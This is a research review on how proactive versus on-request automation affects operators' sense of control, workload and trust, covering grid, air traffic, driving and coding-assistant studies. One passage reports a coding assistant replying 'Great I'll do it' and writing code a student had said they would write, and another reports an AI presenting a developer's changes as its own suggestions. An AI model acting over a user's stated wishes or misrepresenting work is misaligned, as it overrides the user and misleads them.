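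The simplest way to measure how much control people feel is to ask them. But they may answer according to what they think a responsible operator should feel, or judge their control by whether things turned out well. An indirect measure is intentional binding, the tendency to perceive the delay between one's own deliberate act and its effect as shorter than it would otherwise seem. For example, someone might press a button, see a light come on 1.5 seconds later and estimate the delay at 1.2 seconds. If a machine pushes their finger onto the button instead, they might estimate 1.4 seconds. Researchers take the shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, the feeling of causing something to happen.

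### The autopilot experiment

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested whether intentional binding weakens as automation takes over more of a task. Their 13 participants came from the French aerospace laboratory but had no particular expertise in controlling aircraft. They supervised a simulated flight until another aircraft appeared on its path, then resolved the conflict by changing the heading. The software detected every conflict. The rest of the work depended on the level of automation:

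1. The participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it.
2. The system chose the heading, and the participant set and engaged it.
3. The system chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
4. The system did everything while the participant watched.

A green light and a sound signaled that the command had taken effect. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the conflict was resolved. Participants estimated this delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. They completed nine trials at each level, three for each delay, with the levels in random order. After each set of nine, they also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the maneuver, from 0 to 3.

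Participants gave longer time estimates at each higher level of automation (F(3,36) = 26.15, p < 0.01), which suggests that binding weakened. The level of automation explained 69 percent of the variation in estimates that remained after accounting for the actual delays and general differences between people. Participants' ratings of causing the maneuver also fell at each higher level (F(3,36) = 46.20, p < 0.01). Across the four levels, the correlation between a participant's time estimates and ratings averaged −0.84.

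This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because each participant's figure rests on only four points and both measures changed with the level of automation. The two would correlate strongly even if time estimates reflected only how much the system was doing. A better test would check whether, among people working at the same level of automation, those who felt more in control also gave shorter estimates.

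The fourth level is also hard to compare with the others because participants pressed no button and had to time the delay from the light and sound. That can't explain the whole result, because estimates also rose across the other three levels, where participants pressed the same button but had contributed different amounts beforehand.

Workload might explain part of the difference, because researchers have also tried time estimates as a measure of workload, and participants at the lower levels of automation had more to do just before the delay began. The effect also depended on the length of the delay. At 750 milliseconds, the level of automation made no significant difference, so a designer couldn't simply apply the method to any button that gets a quick response.

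The main limitation for understanding proactive assistance is that the system always detected conflicts without being asked, so the experiment showed the effect of software doing more of the work but not the effect of it starting unasked. Berberian and colleagues' method could test the second effect if participants requested the new heading in half the trials and received it unasked in the other half, then set and engaged it themselves in every trial.

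The number of options might also affect how much control operators feel. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on the sense of agency, describes an experiment in which participants felt more agency when they had more actions to choose from, and least when they had only one. An assistant that offers three switching plans unasked might therefore leave operators feeling more in control than one that provides a single plan on request.

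### Choosing measures with SafeTeam's guide

SafeTeam wrote its guide for developers who aren't specialists in human factors. Five of its criteria for a good measure are especially useful here:

- **Sensitivity:** The measure changes when workload, or whatever else it is supposed to measure, changes.
- **Selectivity:** It doesn't change for other reasons. Skin conductance does poorly here if it rises whenever a message surprises the operator.
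- **Diagnosticity:** It distinguishes between causes. The six separate NASA-TLX ratings do this, while a single ISA rating does not.
- **Range:** It works at the levels of workload that occur in the study, from boredom to overload.
- **Intrusiveness:** It doesn't disturb the task or alter what it measures. A good measure has low intrusiveness.

No single measure does well on all five, so SafeTeam recommends combining several. It also considers how quickly a measure registers a change, whether it works across different tasks, what equipment and training it needs, and whether operators accept it. For workload, and for what the guide calls agency and controllability, it selects these measures:

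| Measure | What the person rates | When | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISA | Overall workload, from 1 to 5 | During the task | Novice |
| NASA-TLX | Six sources of workload | After the task | Intermediate |
| Result controllability | Seven statements, including ones on accuracy, control, responsibility and enjoyment | After each task | Novice |
| Perceived agentic capability | Seven statements on the system's freedom and authority to decide | After a trial or the whole task | Novice |
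| We-agency | Who produced the outcome, from 1 (definitely the artificial partner) to 9 (definitely me) | After each trial | Novice |

The controllability questionnaire mixes control with satisfaction. An operator could enjoy using an accurate assistant while having little control over it, so SafeTeam rightly advises analyzing the seven answers separately. Perceived agentic capability describes the system, and a high rating doesn't necessarily mean the operator has little control. A grid operator might consider an assistant highly capable and still be able to stop it at any time.

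The we-agency question comes closest to measuring how much control operators feel they have, but it only makes sense after a specific joint action, such as when an operator carries out a switching action that the assistant proposed. It doesn't suit an operator who has spent an hour monitoring a screen on which nothing went wrong.

SafeTeam's selection includes neither secondary tasks nor intentional binding, presumably because the guide strongly emphasizes ease of use. Intentional binding in particular needs precisely timed delays and many repetitions, which are hard to arrange in ordinary work. None of the five measures in the table captures actual control. The guide does list how often people accept suggestions or intervene, but as measures of trust, and it warns that workload and emotions also affect these counts.

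Even this guide is unclear about the format of NASA-TLX, because it describes 7-point scales but then explains how to calculate a score out of 100. A team that follows it should choose one format and state it in the results.

### Six measures in a grid control room

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) combined several measures to evaluate GridOptions, the tool that offers grid operators several plans for preventing congestion. All eight of the tool's users, who were senior operators, took part. In the first round, each completed a trust questionnaire and worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. The researchers recorded whether the operator succeeded alone, needed help or failed on each task.

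In the second round, three of the eight participants used the tool freely on a few broader tasks while the researchers recorded them. Two of the three had done very well in the first round, and the third less well. All three then filled in NASA-TLX and a standard usability questionnaire. The researchers also compared the recordings with the 20 steps the designers expected operators to take, such as identifying the congested hours and opening a detailed table.

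| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the 11 tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Match with the expected steps | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

Combining these measures is useful because each covers something the others don't. The tasks showed that some operators needed help with the substation drawings, which a high usability score from three people could easily have hidden. The recordings showed that operators sometimes skipped the last two steps because they already knew which switches to use. The trust score was only moderate even though the operators handled the tool well.

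The workload score is hard to believe because it is lower than the scores of 12.0 and 14.8 from people who were only waiting. The tasks were probably very easy for these operators, and the 10-point scales probably couldn't register such small demands. Viebahn and colleagues want to use their results as a baseline for future tools, but a score this low leaves little room for a future tool to reduce it. A more demanding scenario would provide a more useful baseline.

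The study had no comparison version, and the AI never gave poor advice. As Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, results might differ in stressful situations, and it is still unknown how well operators would detect and correct a bad suggestion. The study also did not measure operators' sense of control or their vetoes. These measures were less urgent than they would be for a tool that acts on its own, because GridOptions leaves every decision and action to the operator.

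### A fair comparison

GridOptions would be a good starting point for comparing passive and proactive help. At present, the operator opens the tool after deciding to analyze the next day's congestion. A proactive version could run the same analysis and display the plans as soon as it forecast congestion.

The proactive and passive versions should use the same forecasts and give the same advice in the same words. Their screens should also look the same, except for whatever is needed to request or announce help.

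Matching the amount of help is harder. Suppose operators consult the passive version six times an hour, while the proactive version sends 15 messages. If frustration is higher with the proactive version, the cause could be the nine extra messages rather than who started the exchange. Researchers could record when each passive user asks for help, then give another operator the same help, unasked, at the same points in the same scenario. Both would then receive six messages an hour. But the timing would suit the first operator's needs, so the proactive version may seem worse than it should. A third group could use a proactive assistant with its normal timing. Comparing the first two groups would test the effect of initiative, while the third would show how the product performs as designed.

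If each operator tries both versions, half should start with the passive one and half with the proactive one, because practice or fatigue could affect the results for whichever comes second. Hart also warns that an experience just before a task can affect its workload rating, so a dull session may make the next one seem busier. Operators need a different scenario for each version, because they would remember where the overload occurred. Researchers should also swap the scenarios between versions, in case one is harder.

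Both versions should make some errors, at the same rate. The scenarios could include a forecast overload that does not occur, a real overload that the assistant misses, and a suggested remedy that would make the problem worse. Missed overloads are especially important for the comparison because users of the proactive version may assume that no alert means no overload.

Precision and realism conflict here. Suppose 20 operators each face two wrong actions and cancel 60 percent of them in time. Even if all 40 responses were independent, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points. Including more errors would reduce that margin but make the operators more wary. SafeTeam describes complacency as most typical when automation is highly reliable and the user has not yet seen it fail. Each operator has only one first failure, so researchers should plan it carefully and analyze it separately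 from later ones.

The number of operators a study needs depends on the size of the effect that would matter. Suppose the difference between an operator's two NASA-TLX scores varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 15 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 7.5 points, a researcher needs about 34 operators who each try both versions. Detecting a 5-point difference requires more than 70. With GridOptions' eight users, the average difference would have to reach about 12.5 points to be statistically significant. Running several scenarios per person would make each operator's scores more stable, but it wouldn't make eight people representative of operators elsewhere.

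Finally, operators need enough days with each version for its novelty to wear off. On the first day they may read every unrequested message carefully, and only later learn to dismiss the messages or depend on them. A study could run for several weeks, measure workload and felt control in the first and last weeks, and include an overload near the end that the assistant fails to flag. This could reveal whether operators have come to rely on the assistant's silence.

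## What happens to trust and workload in control rooms, cockpits and cars?

Researchers in these fields have mostly studied a related question, whether automation that changes how much it does during a task works better than automation that stays the same. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 and found average benefits for workload, trust, performance and safety.

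Johnson reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. A positive value means adaptive automation did better than fixed automation or manual work.

| Outcome | Pooled effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Higher trust | 0.40 | Not given |
| Better task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
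| Better safety measures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

If workload ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 means the average person with adaptive automation reports less workload than about 69 percent of people without it. On a NASA-TLX form where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference is 7.5 points. The safety figure combines substitutes for accident data, such as situation awareness and how well people respond when the automation fails, because laboratory studies can rarely measure accidents.

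### What the pooled comparison leaves open

These figures are only indirect evidence about proactive and passive assistance. For example, grid operators whose assistant takes over routine switching when a storm begins may report less workload than operators without an assistant simply because they have help. A comparison with fixed automation avoids that problem, but fixed automation stays on throughout, so its users don't have to ask for help either.

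Johnson also pools adaptive automation with adaptable automation, where the user changes the division of labor. The two may well have different effects. Johnson cites experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which people under high stress worked more actively and were more self-confident with adaptable automation.

The methods are another reason for caution. Johnson's search returned 280 records. About 50 seemed relevant enough to read in full, and about 15 of those lacked human data or usable statistics. Johnson planned to report how much results varied across the remaining studies but did not, so the average could hide settings in which adaptive automation did harm. For example, if the true effect on workload varied between settings with a standard deviation of 0.4, an average reduction of 0.50 would still mean that adaptive automation increased workload in about 11 percent of settings.

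The three intervals all extend exactly 0.25 in each direction, which would be surprising if different numbers of studies measured each outcome. Johnson marks them as approximate, and they are best treated as rough guides. They are also hard to check because Johnson doesn't list the 35 studies. Two studies that Johnson cites on keeping workload at moderate levels, Park and colleagues (2018) and Wang and colleagues (2020), are missing from the references.

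Johnson says only that the interval for trust is wider than the others. An interval extending 0.30 in each direction would run from 0.10 to 0.70 and exclude zero, but one extending 0.45 would include zero, and the studies as a whole might then show no effect on trust. The trust category also combines questionnaires with measures of appropriate reliance, so even a precise figure wouldn't show whether people's attitudes or their behavior had changed.

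### More automation, worse recovery

Johnson contrasts these benefits with the trade-off that Onnasch and colleagues described in a 2014 meta-analysis. The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the automation did more of the work within a stage, such as analyzing information, or extended to a later stage, such as choosing an action.

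Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. More automation was associated with better routine performance (0.51), but also with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34), and with poorer situation awareness (−0.29).

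The result for workload was weaker. Across 12 studies, workload fell with more automation in six, rose in two and showed no relation in four, with an average tau of −0.24. Onnasch and colleagues give a p-value of 0.056, but the t value they report (−1.28) corresponds to a one-tailed p of about 0.11. More automation therefore doesn't reliably reduce the user's workload.

Performance after an automation breakdown fell most when automation went from analyzing a situation to choosing an action. In the six studies that compared automation on both sides of this boundary, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation.

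A recommendation crosses this boundary and a warning doesn't, regardless of who starts the exchange. A proactive warning could therefore do less harm to an operator's ability to recover than passive advice does.

Johnson argues that adaptive automation can reduce the trade-off by returning tasks to people at intervals. The pooled safety effect of 0.30 is consistent with this argument, but there is almost no evidence about whether people keep their skills. Only two of Johnson's studies tested manual performance afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed support, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive support.

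The older findings may not carry over to real control rooms either. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because its behavior emerges from many interacting parts. Most of the 18 experiments used students, who had hours at most to learn the task. A grid operator can draw on years of experience when an assistant fails, but could also become dependent on it over years of use.

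### Aid only when the load is high

One of the more favorable experiments in Johnson's review is by De Visser and Parasuraman (2011). Participants carried out a simulated reconnaissance mission with robots. They worked without target-recognition software, with imperfect software that was always on, or with an adaptive version of it that came on only when the task load was high. They reported less workload with the adaptive version than in either other condition, and they trusted it more than the always-on version.

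Johnson thinks users trusted the adaptive aid more because it avoided both helping too little and helping too much. A simpler explanation may be that an imperfect aid that is off half the time has fewer chances to make visible mistakes. If it makes ten mistakes an hour when it's always on, it might make only five when it's on for half the mission. To test this, researchers could add a group whose aid is on for the same total time but at random moments. If that group trusted the aid just as much, good timing wouldn't be the reason for the higher trust.

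*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes a test of an assistant that responded to the user's measured workload. Twenty-four participants each supervised a swarm of simulated drones for 20 minutes. Their main task was to find and neutralize hostile vehicles, but they also had to respond within two minutes to messages about where vehicles might be.

Software estimated each participant's workload on a five-level scale, using the number of pending tasks, how closely the participant followed procedures, performance and pupil size. At level 4, unprocessed messages and areas without drones began to flash. At level 5, the assistant also marked the positions from the messages on the map, sent drones to empty areas and inspected vehicles by itself. The help was proactive at both levels because participants didn't have to ask for it, but it changed from information to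 action as workload rose.

Rauffet compared the results with those of 22 people who had completed the same scenario without help. The group with the assistant handled messages better, detected a larger share of the vehicles and followed the procedures more closely, but didn't neutralize significantly more vehicles. Participants spent less time at level 4, but their time at level 5 didn't change significantly and their average workload didn't fall.

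Rauffet explains that this task creates its own work, because a participant who finds more vehicles then has to deal with them. The assistant may therefore have raised output for the same effort. Similarly, flashing messages remind users of a task they had dropped, perhaps deliberately to cope, rather than removing one.

The comparison wasn't randomized, because the group without help came from an earlier experiment. Rauffet nevertheless describes the workload analysis as a paired test, which would suit two measurements of the same people. The workload estimate also includes performance and adherence to procedures, which the assistant improved directly, so it could fall even if participants felt just as busy. In the earlier experiment, the estimate had a correlation of 0.53 with people's own ratings, so the two could differ substantially. Rauffet reports no trust ratings.

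### Recommendations before the alarm

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to comparing passive and proactive help. Participants operated a simulated formaldehyde plant during three faults, such as a failure of the automatic pressure control in a methanol tank. Each scenario lasted 15 to 18 minutes.

One group had only passive help. When an alarm sounded, participants clicked on it and followed the written procedure on the screen. The other group had the same procedures and a panel of AI suggestions. The panel could show the cause of a coming failure before the alarm sounded, and it gave a shortened procedure and often an exact valve setting. A box blinked whenever the suggestion changed. Participants had to acknowledge the suggestion and carry it out by hand, so they made the final decision.

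The group with AI reported less workload on NASA-TLX, reacted and recovered faster, and followed the correct procedure more accurately. It also had fewer alarms, presumably because participants sometimes fixed a problem before it triggered an alarm. But it scored lower on both situation awareness questionnaires. Abbas and colleagues mention increased situation awareness in their summary, which contradicts their own comparison of the groups.

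Abbas and colleagues report that overall performance was better without AI, but this result is hard to interpret. They define overall performance as how quickly participants recovered from the fault, but the group with AI recovered faster. Elsewhere they describe it as how correctly participants stabilized the plant. The two groups were nearly equal in whether they recovered and in how serious the consequences were. When there were many alarms at once, participants with AI found it hard to rescue the plant while following the suggestions precisely.

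Abbas and colleagues report 47 participants, but the groups of 23 and 25 add up to 48. They compare the groups on a chart of averages without significance tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The AI panel also provided better content than the written procedures, including causes and exact settings, so a passive version with the same content might have reduced workload just as much.

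Only the group with AI answered questions about trust, so the study can't show whether unrequested help raised or lowered it. Within that group, people who trusted the AI more tended to react faster and have a slower pulse. People who rated the AI as adding more to their workload also reacted faster and had fewer alarms. Abbas and colleagues find this surprising, but perhaps the participants who used the suggestions most both benefited more from them and had more to read.

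These patterns are at best suggestions for further research, because Abbas and colleagues looked for correlations above 0.4 among a large number of measures. Even 30 measures make 435 pairs, and about 22 of those would pass a 5 percent significance test by chance if the measures were unrelated.

### What controllers would delegate

Trust scores show little about which tasks people would hand over and why. Lundberg, Klang and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management*, explored this at a workshop with a handful of Swedish air traffic control experts, two of whom had 25 and 35 years of experience. The workshop produced fairly specific objections but no trust or workload scores.

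The experts discussed three versions of an assistant called DEMA. Lundberg and colleagues had prepared two of them in a traffic simulator, where two participants tried them out:

- **Coordination:** DEMA made contact from a neighboring sector to agree on a route near the border between the sectors.
- **Conflict resolution:** DEMA asked to manage one aircraft and keep it away from three others.

In both versions, a timer ran during each exchange. If the controller did nothing, DEMA took a default action, as an assistant with a veto window would.

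The controllers thought coordination was workable but distrusted conflict resolution. They didn't know how DEMA would respond if another aircraft requested a new route, which could happen at any time. They also worried that DEMA would solve the ordinary conflicts and return the difficult ones to controllers who were out of practice. This is the trade-off described in the 2014 meta-analysis.

More information wouldn't necessarily have reassured the controllers. DEMA displayed details of the conflict, but they would already know these from watching their own sector. They wanted to know which factors DEMA would take into account and how flexibly it would respond if another aircraft changed its plans.

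Workshop participants designed a third version for a flight from Norway to Poland that has to wait for a shorter route. A restricted area initially blocks the direct path, and it can take 30 minutes before the aircraft is free to turn. The controller tells DEMA to monitor the flight, and DEMA alerts the controller when the direct route no longer crosses the restricted area. The controller then needs about ten seconds to check the new route for conflicts with other aircraft.

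DEMA could save considerable time. Suppose a controller without it checks the flight every two minutes for half an hour, taking ten seconds each time. The checks take two and a half minutes in total and interrupt other work 15 times. With DEMA, the controller gives one instruction and makes one final check. This help is only mildly proactive, since the controller chooses in advance what DEMA will report, and it may not count as proactive at all under Tang and colleagues' strict test.

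The controllers trusted DEMA to check for restricted areas but not for conflicts, although it would use an existing software tool for each check. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that the controllers' trust in DEMA depended on their trust in these tools. Alternatively, the controllers may have been more cautious about safety than about saving fuel. It may also matter that a restricted area stays in one place, while other aircraft can change course after the check. An experiment could test this by having DEMA check for areas that move, such as storms.

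### Before, during or after the event

Most of these studies changed both the content and the timing of help. In *Proactive Artificial Intelligence*, Piersigilli and Caruso (2026) kept the content nearly constant and varied only the timing. Their 28 participants, all students aged 22 to 26, wore virtual reality headsets and rode as tourists in a simulated self-driving car. The car's assistant gave commercial recommendations, information about attractions, and alerts about safety or fatigue, each followed by a yes-or-no choice.

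An anticipatory prompt came before the event it concerned, a real-time prompt during it, and a reflective prompt after it. Every participant received all three, in one of three orders, and completed questionnaires after each.

| Average rating | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 3.97 | 4.17 | 3.54 |
| Trust | 5.43 | 5.22 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness and acceptability | 4.95 | 4.74 | 3.98 |
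| Overall experience | 5.27 | 4.87 | 4.23 |

Participants trusted the assistant 0.52 points more when it spoke before the event than after it (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). The difference in usefulness was almost a full point (0.71 to 1.22). Prompts during the event also scored higher than prompts after it on both measures.

Early prompts had a much smaller advantage over prompts during the event. The differences in trust (0.21 points, −0.03 to 0.44) and workload (0.20 points, −0.04 to 0.44) could both be due to chance, and only overall experience was significantly better with early prompts. The evidence is therefore stronger for avoiding late prompts than for choosing early prompts over ones during the event.

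Late prompts caused the least workload, even though participants liked them least. This makes sense, because there is little to decide about an event that is over. Designers shouldn't aim only for a low workload score, since an assistant could achieve one by giving advice too late to use.

Each participant received only one prompt from each category, so the trust ratings reflect very brief experience with the assistant. The simulation also had no response deadline and paused after each answer, which made the prompts less disruptive than they would be in traffic. Every prompt was unrequested, and the study had no group that went without prompts or could ask for the same information. Piersigilli and Caruso can therefore say which timing people prefer, but not whether they would prefer a passive assistant.

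The participants were also passengers, with nothing to supervise. In today's partly automated cars, the driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe some studies of such cars that found workload departed from a suitable level, and others that found it was about the same as in manual driving.

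### The work of watching the helper

Workload can be similar with and without automation because automation adds work as well as removing it. The person responsible for the outcome has to watch the system, check what it proposes and correct its mistakes. A partly automated car does much of the steering and braking, but the driver now has to notice when it is about to do either one badly.

Suppose a grid operator deals with six overloads an hour. Solving each one takes four minutes, and watching the grid for new ones takes five minutes in total, so the work takes 29 minutes. A proactive assistant then proposes remedies for all six overloads, plus four that turn out to be unnecessary. If the operator can check each of the ten proposals in one minute, the total falls to 15 minutes, including the five minutes of watching. If each check takes two and a half minutes, the total is 30 minutes, one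 minute more than without the assistant.

Whether help reduces workload therefore depends heavily on how long the help takes to check compared with doing the task, and on how much of it is needless. A passive assistant gives less needless help, since operators rarely ask for proposals they don't need. A proactive one can still reduce workload more if it finds problems that would have taken the operator a long time to notice.

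*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, an experimental thesis, compares a computer that suggests a new division of tasks with one that imposes it, and identifies having to accept each suggestion as an extra load on the operator. Imposing the change removes that step, but the operator then has to notice the change. Controllers in CODA's small trial had the related burden of monitoring the aircraft that the AI was handling.

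Operators can also reduce their workload by supervising less. In the example, an operator who assumes the assistant will catch every overload can stop watching the grid, which saves another five minutes an hour. One who accepts proposals without checking them saves even more time. Both would report a low workload until the assistant missed an overload or proposed the wrong switch.

This makes the lower workload in the formaldehyde study hard to judge. Participants with AI looked more at its suggestions and less at the written procedures, and they scored lower on situation awareness. Those who thought it was important to check the suggestions opened more of the plant's displays and looked at them for longer. Workload may therefore have been lower partly because participants checked less.

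## What happens when programming and office assistants offer help unasked?

Studies of control rooms, cockpits and cars have rarely compared unrequested help with the same help on request. Studies of programming assistants come closer to this comparison, because researchers can give all participants the same language model and vary whether it waits for a prompt.

### Three versions of one programming assistant

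*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) tested a programming assistant with 18 computer science students aged 19 to 24. Each student used three versions of it to write small Python programs, such as an event scheduler, and had up to 30 minutes per program. All three versions ran on GPT-4 with the same basic instructions.

- **Prompted:** The assistant responded only to chat messages and to comments in the code.
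- **Proactive:** It also sent messages and edited the code unasked.
- **Proactive with presence:** It did the same, but a moving cursor showed where it was working and a bubble showed what it was doing. Students could also attach a conversation to a particular line.

The assistant could offer unrequested help after a student finished a block of code, ran the program, pasted several lines, wrote a comment, selected code for 15 seconds, or did nothing for 30 seconds. After each of these events, the model determined whether to offer help. If a student ignored an offer that followed a pause or a selection, the assistant waited longer the next time.

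| Average | Prompted | Proactive | Proactive with presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of disruption, from 1 to 7 | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of what the AI was doing, from 1 to 7 | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| Time to take in each response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |

Students found both proactive versions significantly more disruptive than the prompted one. Pu and colleagues conclude that the visible presence eased the disruption, but the ratings of the two proactive versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.131). Eight students said the presence made them more aware of the AI's actions, while others found it distracting or thought it took up too much screen space.

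The shorter reading times are for single responses, so they don't necessarily mean that students had less work overall. The proactive versions produced many small messages, some of which only acknowledged finished code and asked whether the student needed more help. Students took about 17 minutes per program on average, with no significant difference between versions. The time they spent writing each message to the assistant didn't differ significantly either, although several said that the prompted version took more effort. The study therefore gives much better evidence that unrequested help felt disruptive than that it saved work.

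Some of the disruption came from confusion about whose turn it was. One student told the assistant they would write an import statement themselves, but it replied "Great I'll do it" and wrote the statement.

### More tests passed, but less welcome when it came often

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a clearer gain in output. Their 65 participants, also students, spent 20 minutes coding with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive assistants. Some tasks involved extending a program for an online store, and others involved unfamiliar software packages.

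The standard proactive assistant waited until the programmer had paused for five seconds, and left at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions. It showed three suggestions at a time as one-line summaries, which the programmer could expand or delete. When the program produced an error, the assistant offered help immediately. Another version added a button that previewed a suggestion as an edit to the code. A "persistent" version cut the minimum gap between sets from 20 seconds to five, showed five suggestions at a time and had fewer instructions about what to suggest.

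| Proactive assistant | Increase in test cases passed | Participants who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.0% | 90% |
| With preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

All three increases were statistically significant. The persistent assistant raised output about as much as the version with previews, but participants called it distracting and annoying, and fewer than half preferred it to ordinary chat.

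Participants opened an average of 9.5 suggestions per task with the persistent assistant and copied 2.1. With the standard one, they opened 6.4 and copied 3.1. These differences weren't significant, but they suggest that frequent suggestions gave people more to read and less they could use. The persistent assistant's suggestions also differed in content, so frequency may not be the only reason people disliked it.

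A bigger problem is that the ordinary chat assistant couldn't see the participant's code. One participant called it "pretty useless" for that reason. The proactive assistants could see the code and also offered suggestions unasked, so either difference could explain the gain. Participants could also press a button to request suggestions. They did so 1.7 times per task with the standard proactive assistant and 2.9 times with the preview version, so they evidently valued the suggestions even when they had to ask. A fairer baseline would be an assistant that reads the code but shows suggestions only when someone presses the button.

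The kind of suggestion also mattered. Participants formally accepted 69 suggestions, including 18 ideas for new functions and 18 warnings about hidden bugs, but only one explanation of existing code and one pointer to documentation. Of the six suggestions they rejected, five proposed making working code more efficient or better organized. The tasks rewarded correct code, so a programmer preparing software for long-term use might choose differently.

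### Which moments get a response?

Interruptions matter more to professional developers working on their own projects than to students in a short experiment. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 15 such developers over five working days. They used Fleet, a code editor from JetBrains, with an added feature that offered to improve their code. A small notice appeared at one of three moments, and the developer could open the suggestion, dismiss it or ignore it.

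| Moment | Offers | Opened | Dismissed or ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer had given the AI an ambiguous instruction | 35 | 46% | 54% |
| The developer had declined an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% | 69% |
| The developer had committed changes, which records a finished piece of work | 155 | 52% | 48% |

Developers actively dismissed 62 percent of the offers that followed a declined edit, and one developer compared them to advertising. They were more willing to look at a review of their work after a commit, when they had finished a step.

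The evidence that a declined edit is a poor time to offer help is stronger than the evidence that a commit is the best time. In a rough calculation that treats every offer as independent, the gap between commits and declined edits is about 2.4 standard errors, which is statistically significant, while the gap between commits and ambiguous instructions is only 0.7. Even the larger gap is less certain than this calculation suggests, because each developer received many offers and a few developers could account for much of the difference.

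The offers differed in content as well as timing. After a commit, the AI offered to review finished work, but after a declined edit, it offered more help to a user who had just turned help down. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to offer the same review at both moments.

The developers could find the feature easy to use and helpful without trusting its suggestions. Only 27 percent rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47 percent felt comfortable accepting them. Yet they gave the feature a good average usability score of 72.8 out of 100, and 66 percent said it helped them finish tasks faster. One developer complained that the AI had summarized a commit and presented the changes as its own suggestions. Another was glad that it had pointed out a possible error in loading a file.

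Kuo and colleagues also report that developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to code when the AI had started the exchange, and 101 seconds when they had started it themselves. This is weak evidence of lower workload. Of the AI responses that developers had requested, 42 percent were example snippets, which take effort to adapt, compared with 15 percent of the unrequested ones. Most of the unrequested code came as patches that developers could apply directly. The statistical test was also meant for matched pairs, but Kuo and colleagues used it to compare randomly drawn sets of 33 sessions.

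Pu and colleagues' six triggers help explain why offers of help work better at some moments than at others. Students engaged with 73 percent of offers made after they pasted several lines, 69 percent after they wrote a comment and 67 percent after they ran the program. But they ignored about half of the offers made when they finished a block of code, although this also marks the end of a step. Running a program often produces an error the assistant can help with, while finishing a block may leave it with nothing useful to add. A well-timed offer therefore seems to require both a break in the work and useful help to give.

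Pu and colleagues emphasize that disruptions were most common while students were writing planned code, with 18 cases, but this stage also accounted for 38 percent of the 1,004 exchanges with the AI, so fewer than 5 percent of its exchanges were disruptive. The rate was about 1.5 percent during debugging and roughly 9 percent in the remaining stages, mainly analyzing, planning and tidying code. These rates include exchanges that students started themselves, but they suggest that interruptions may do as much harm when people are thinking about code as when they are typing it.

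The two student experiments seem to conflict on whether a pause is a good time to offer help. Pu and colleagues found that 30 seconds of inactivity was a poor trigger, because students were often thinking hard and wanted to try on their own first. Chen and colleagues' assistant offered help after a pause of only five seconds, yet most participants liked it. The form of the help may explain the difference, since a one-line summary in a side panel is easier to ignore than a message that calls for a reply.

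### Timing help by signs of overload

An assistant that could distinguish thinking from struggling wouldn't need to rely on pauses. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) tried to detect struggling from skin conductance and mouse movements. Their 32 participants answered general knowledge questions in blocks of 20. When a participant's estimated overload passed a threshold, a window offered help. Those who accepted could select any part of the question, and a language model explained it.

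The system adjusted its threshold after every question. If someone answered wrongly without being offered help, it lowered the threshold by four steps so that help would come sooner. If someone declined help and answered correctly, it raised the threshold by four steps. Participants also used a version that reversed these adjustments and one that made random ones.

| Average | Well timed | Reversed | Random |
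|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62% | 51% | 55% |
| Offers per 20 questions | 14.0 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| Share of offers accepted | 68% | 39% | 44% |
| Effort (lower is better) | 2.66 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Belief that the system acts in the user's interest, from 1 to 5 | 3.75 | 3.08 | 3.41 |

The well-timed version did significantly better than the other two on every measure in the table except the number of offers, which didn't differ significantly. This is some of the most direct evidence that timing affects trust, because all three versions used the same model and gave the same kind of explanation. The evidence on workload is narrower, since Liu and colleagues report only two of the six NASA-TLX scales, effort and performance.

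Liu and colleagues also highlight a rise in accuracy from 41 to 62 percent. The 41 percent comes from a calibration block that every participant completed first, so practice could explain part of the rise. It is fairer to compare the 62 percent with the 51 and 55 percent for the other two versions, because the three versions came in random order.

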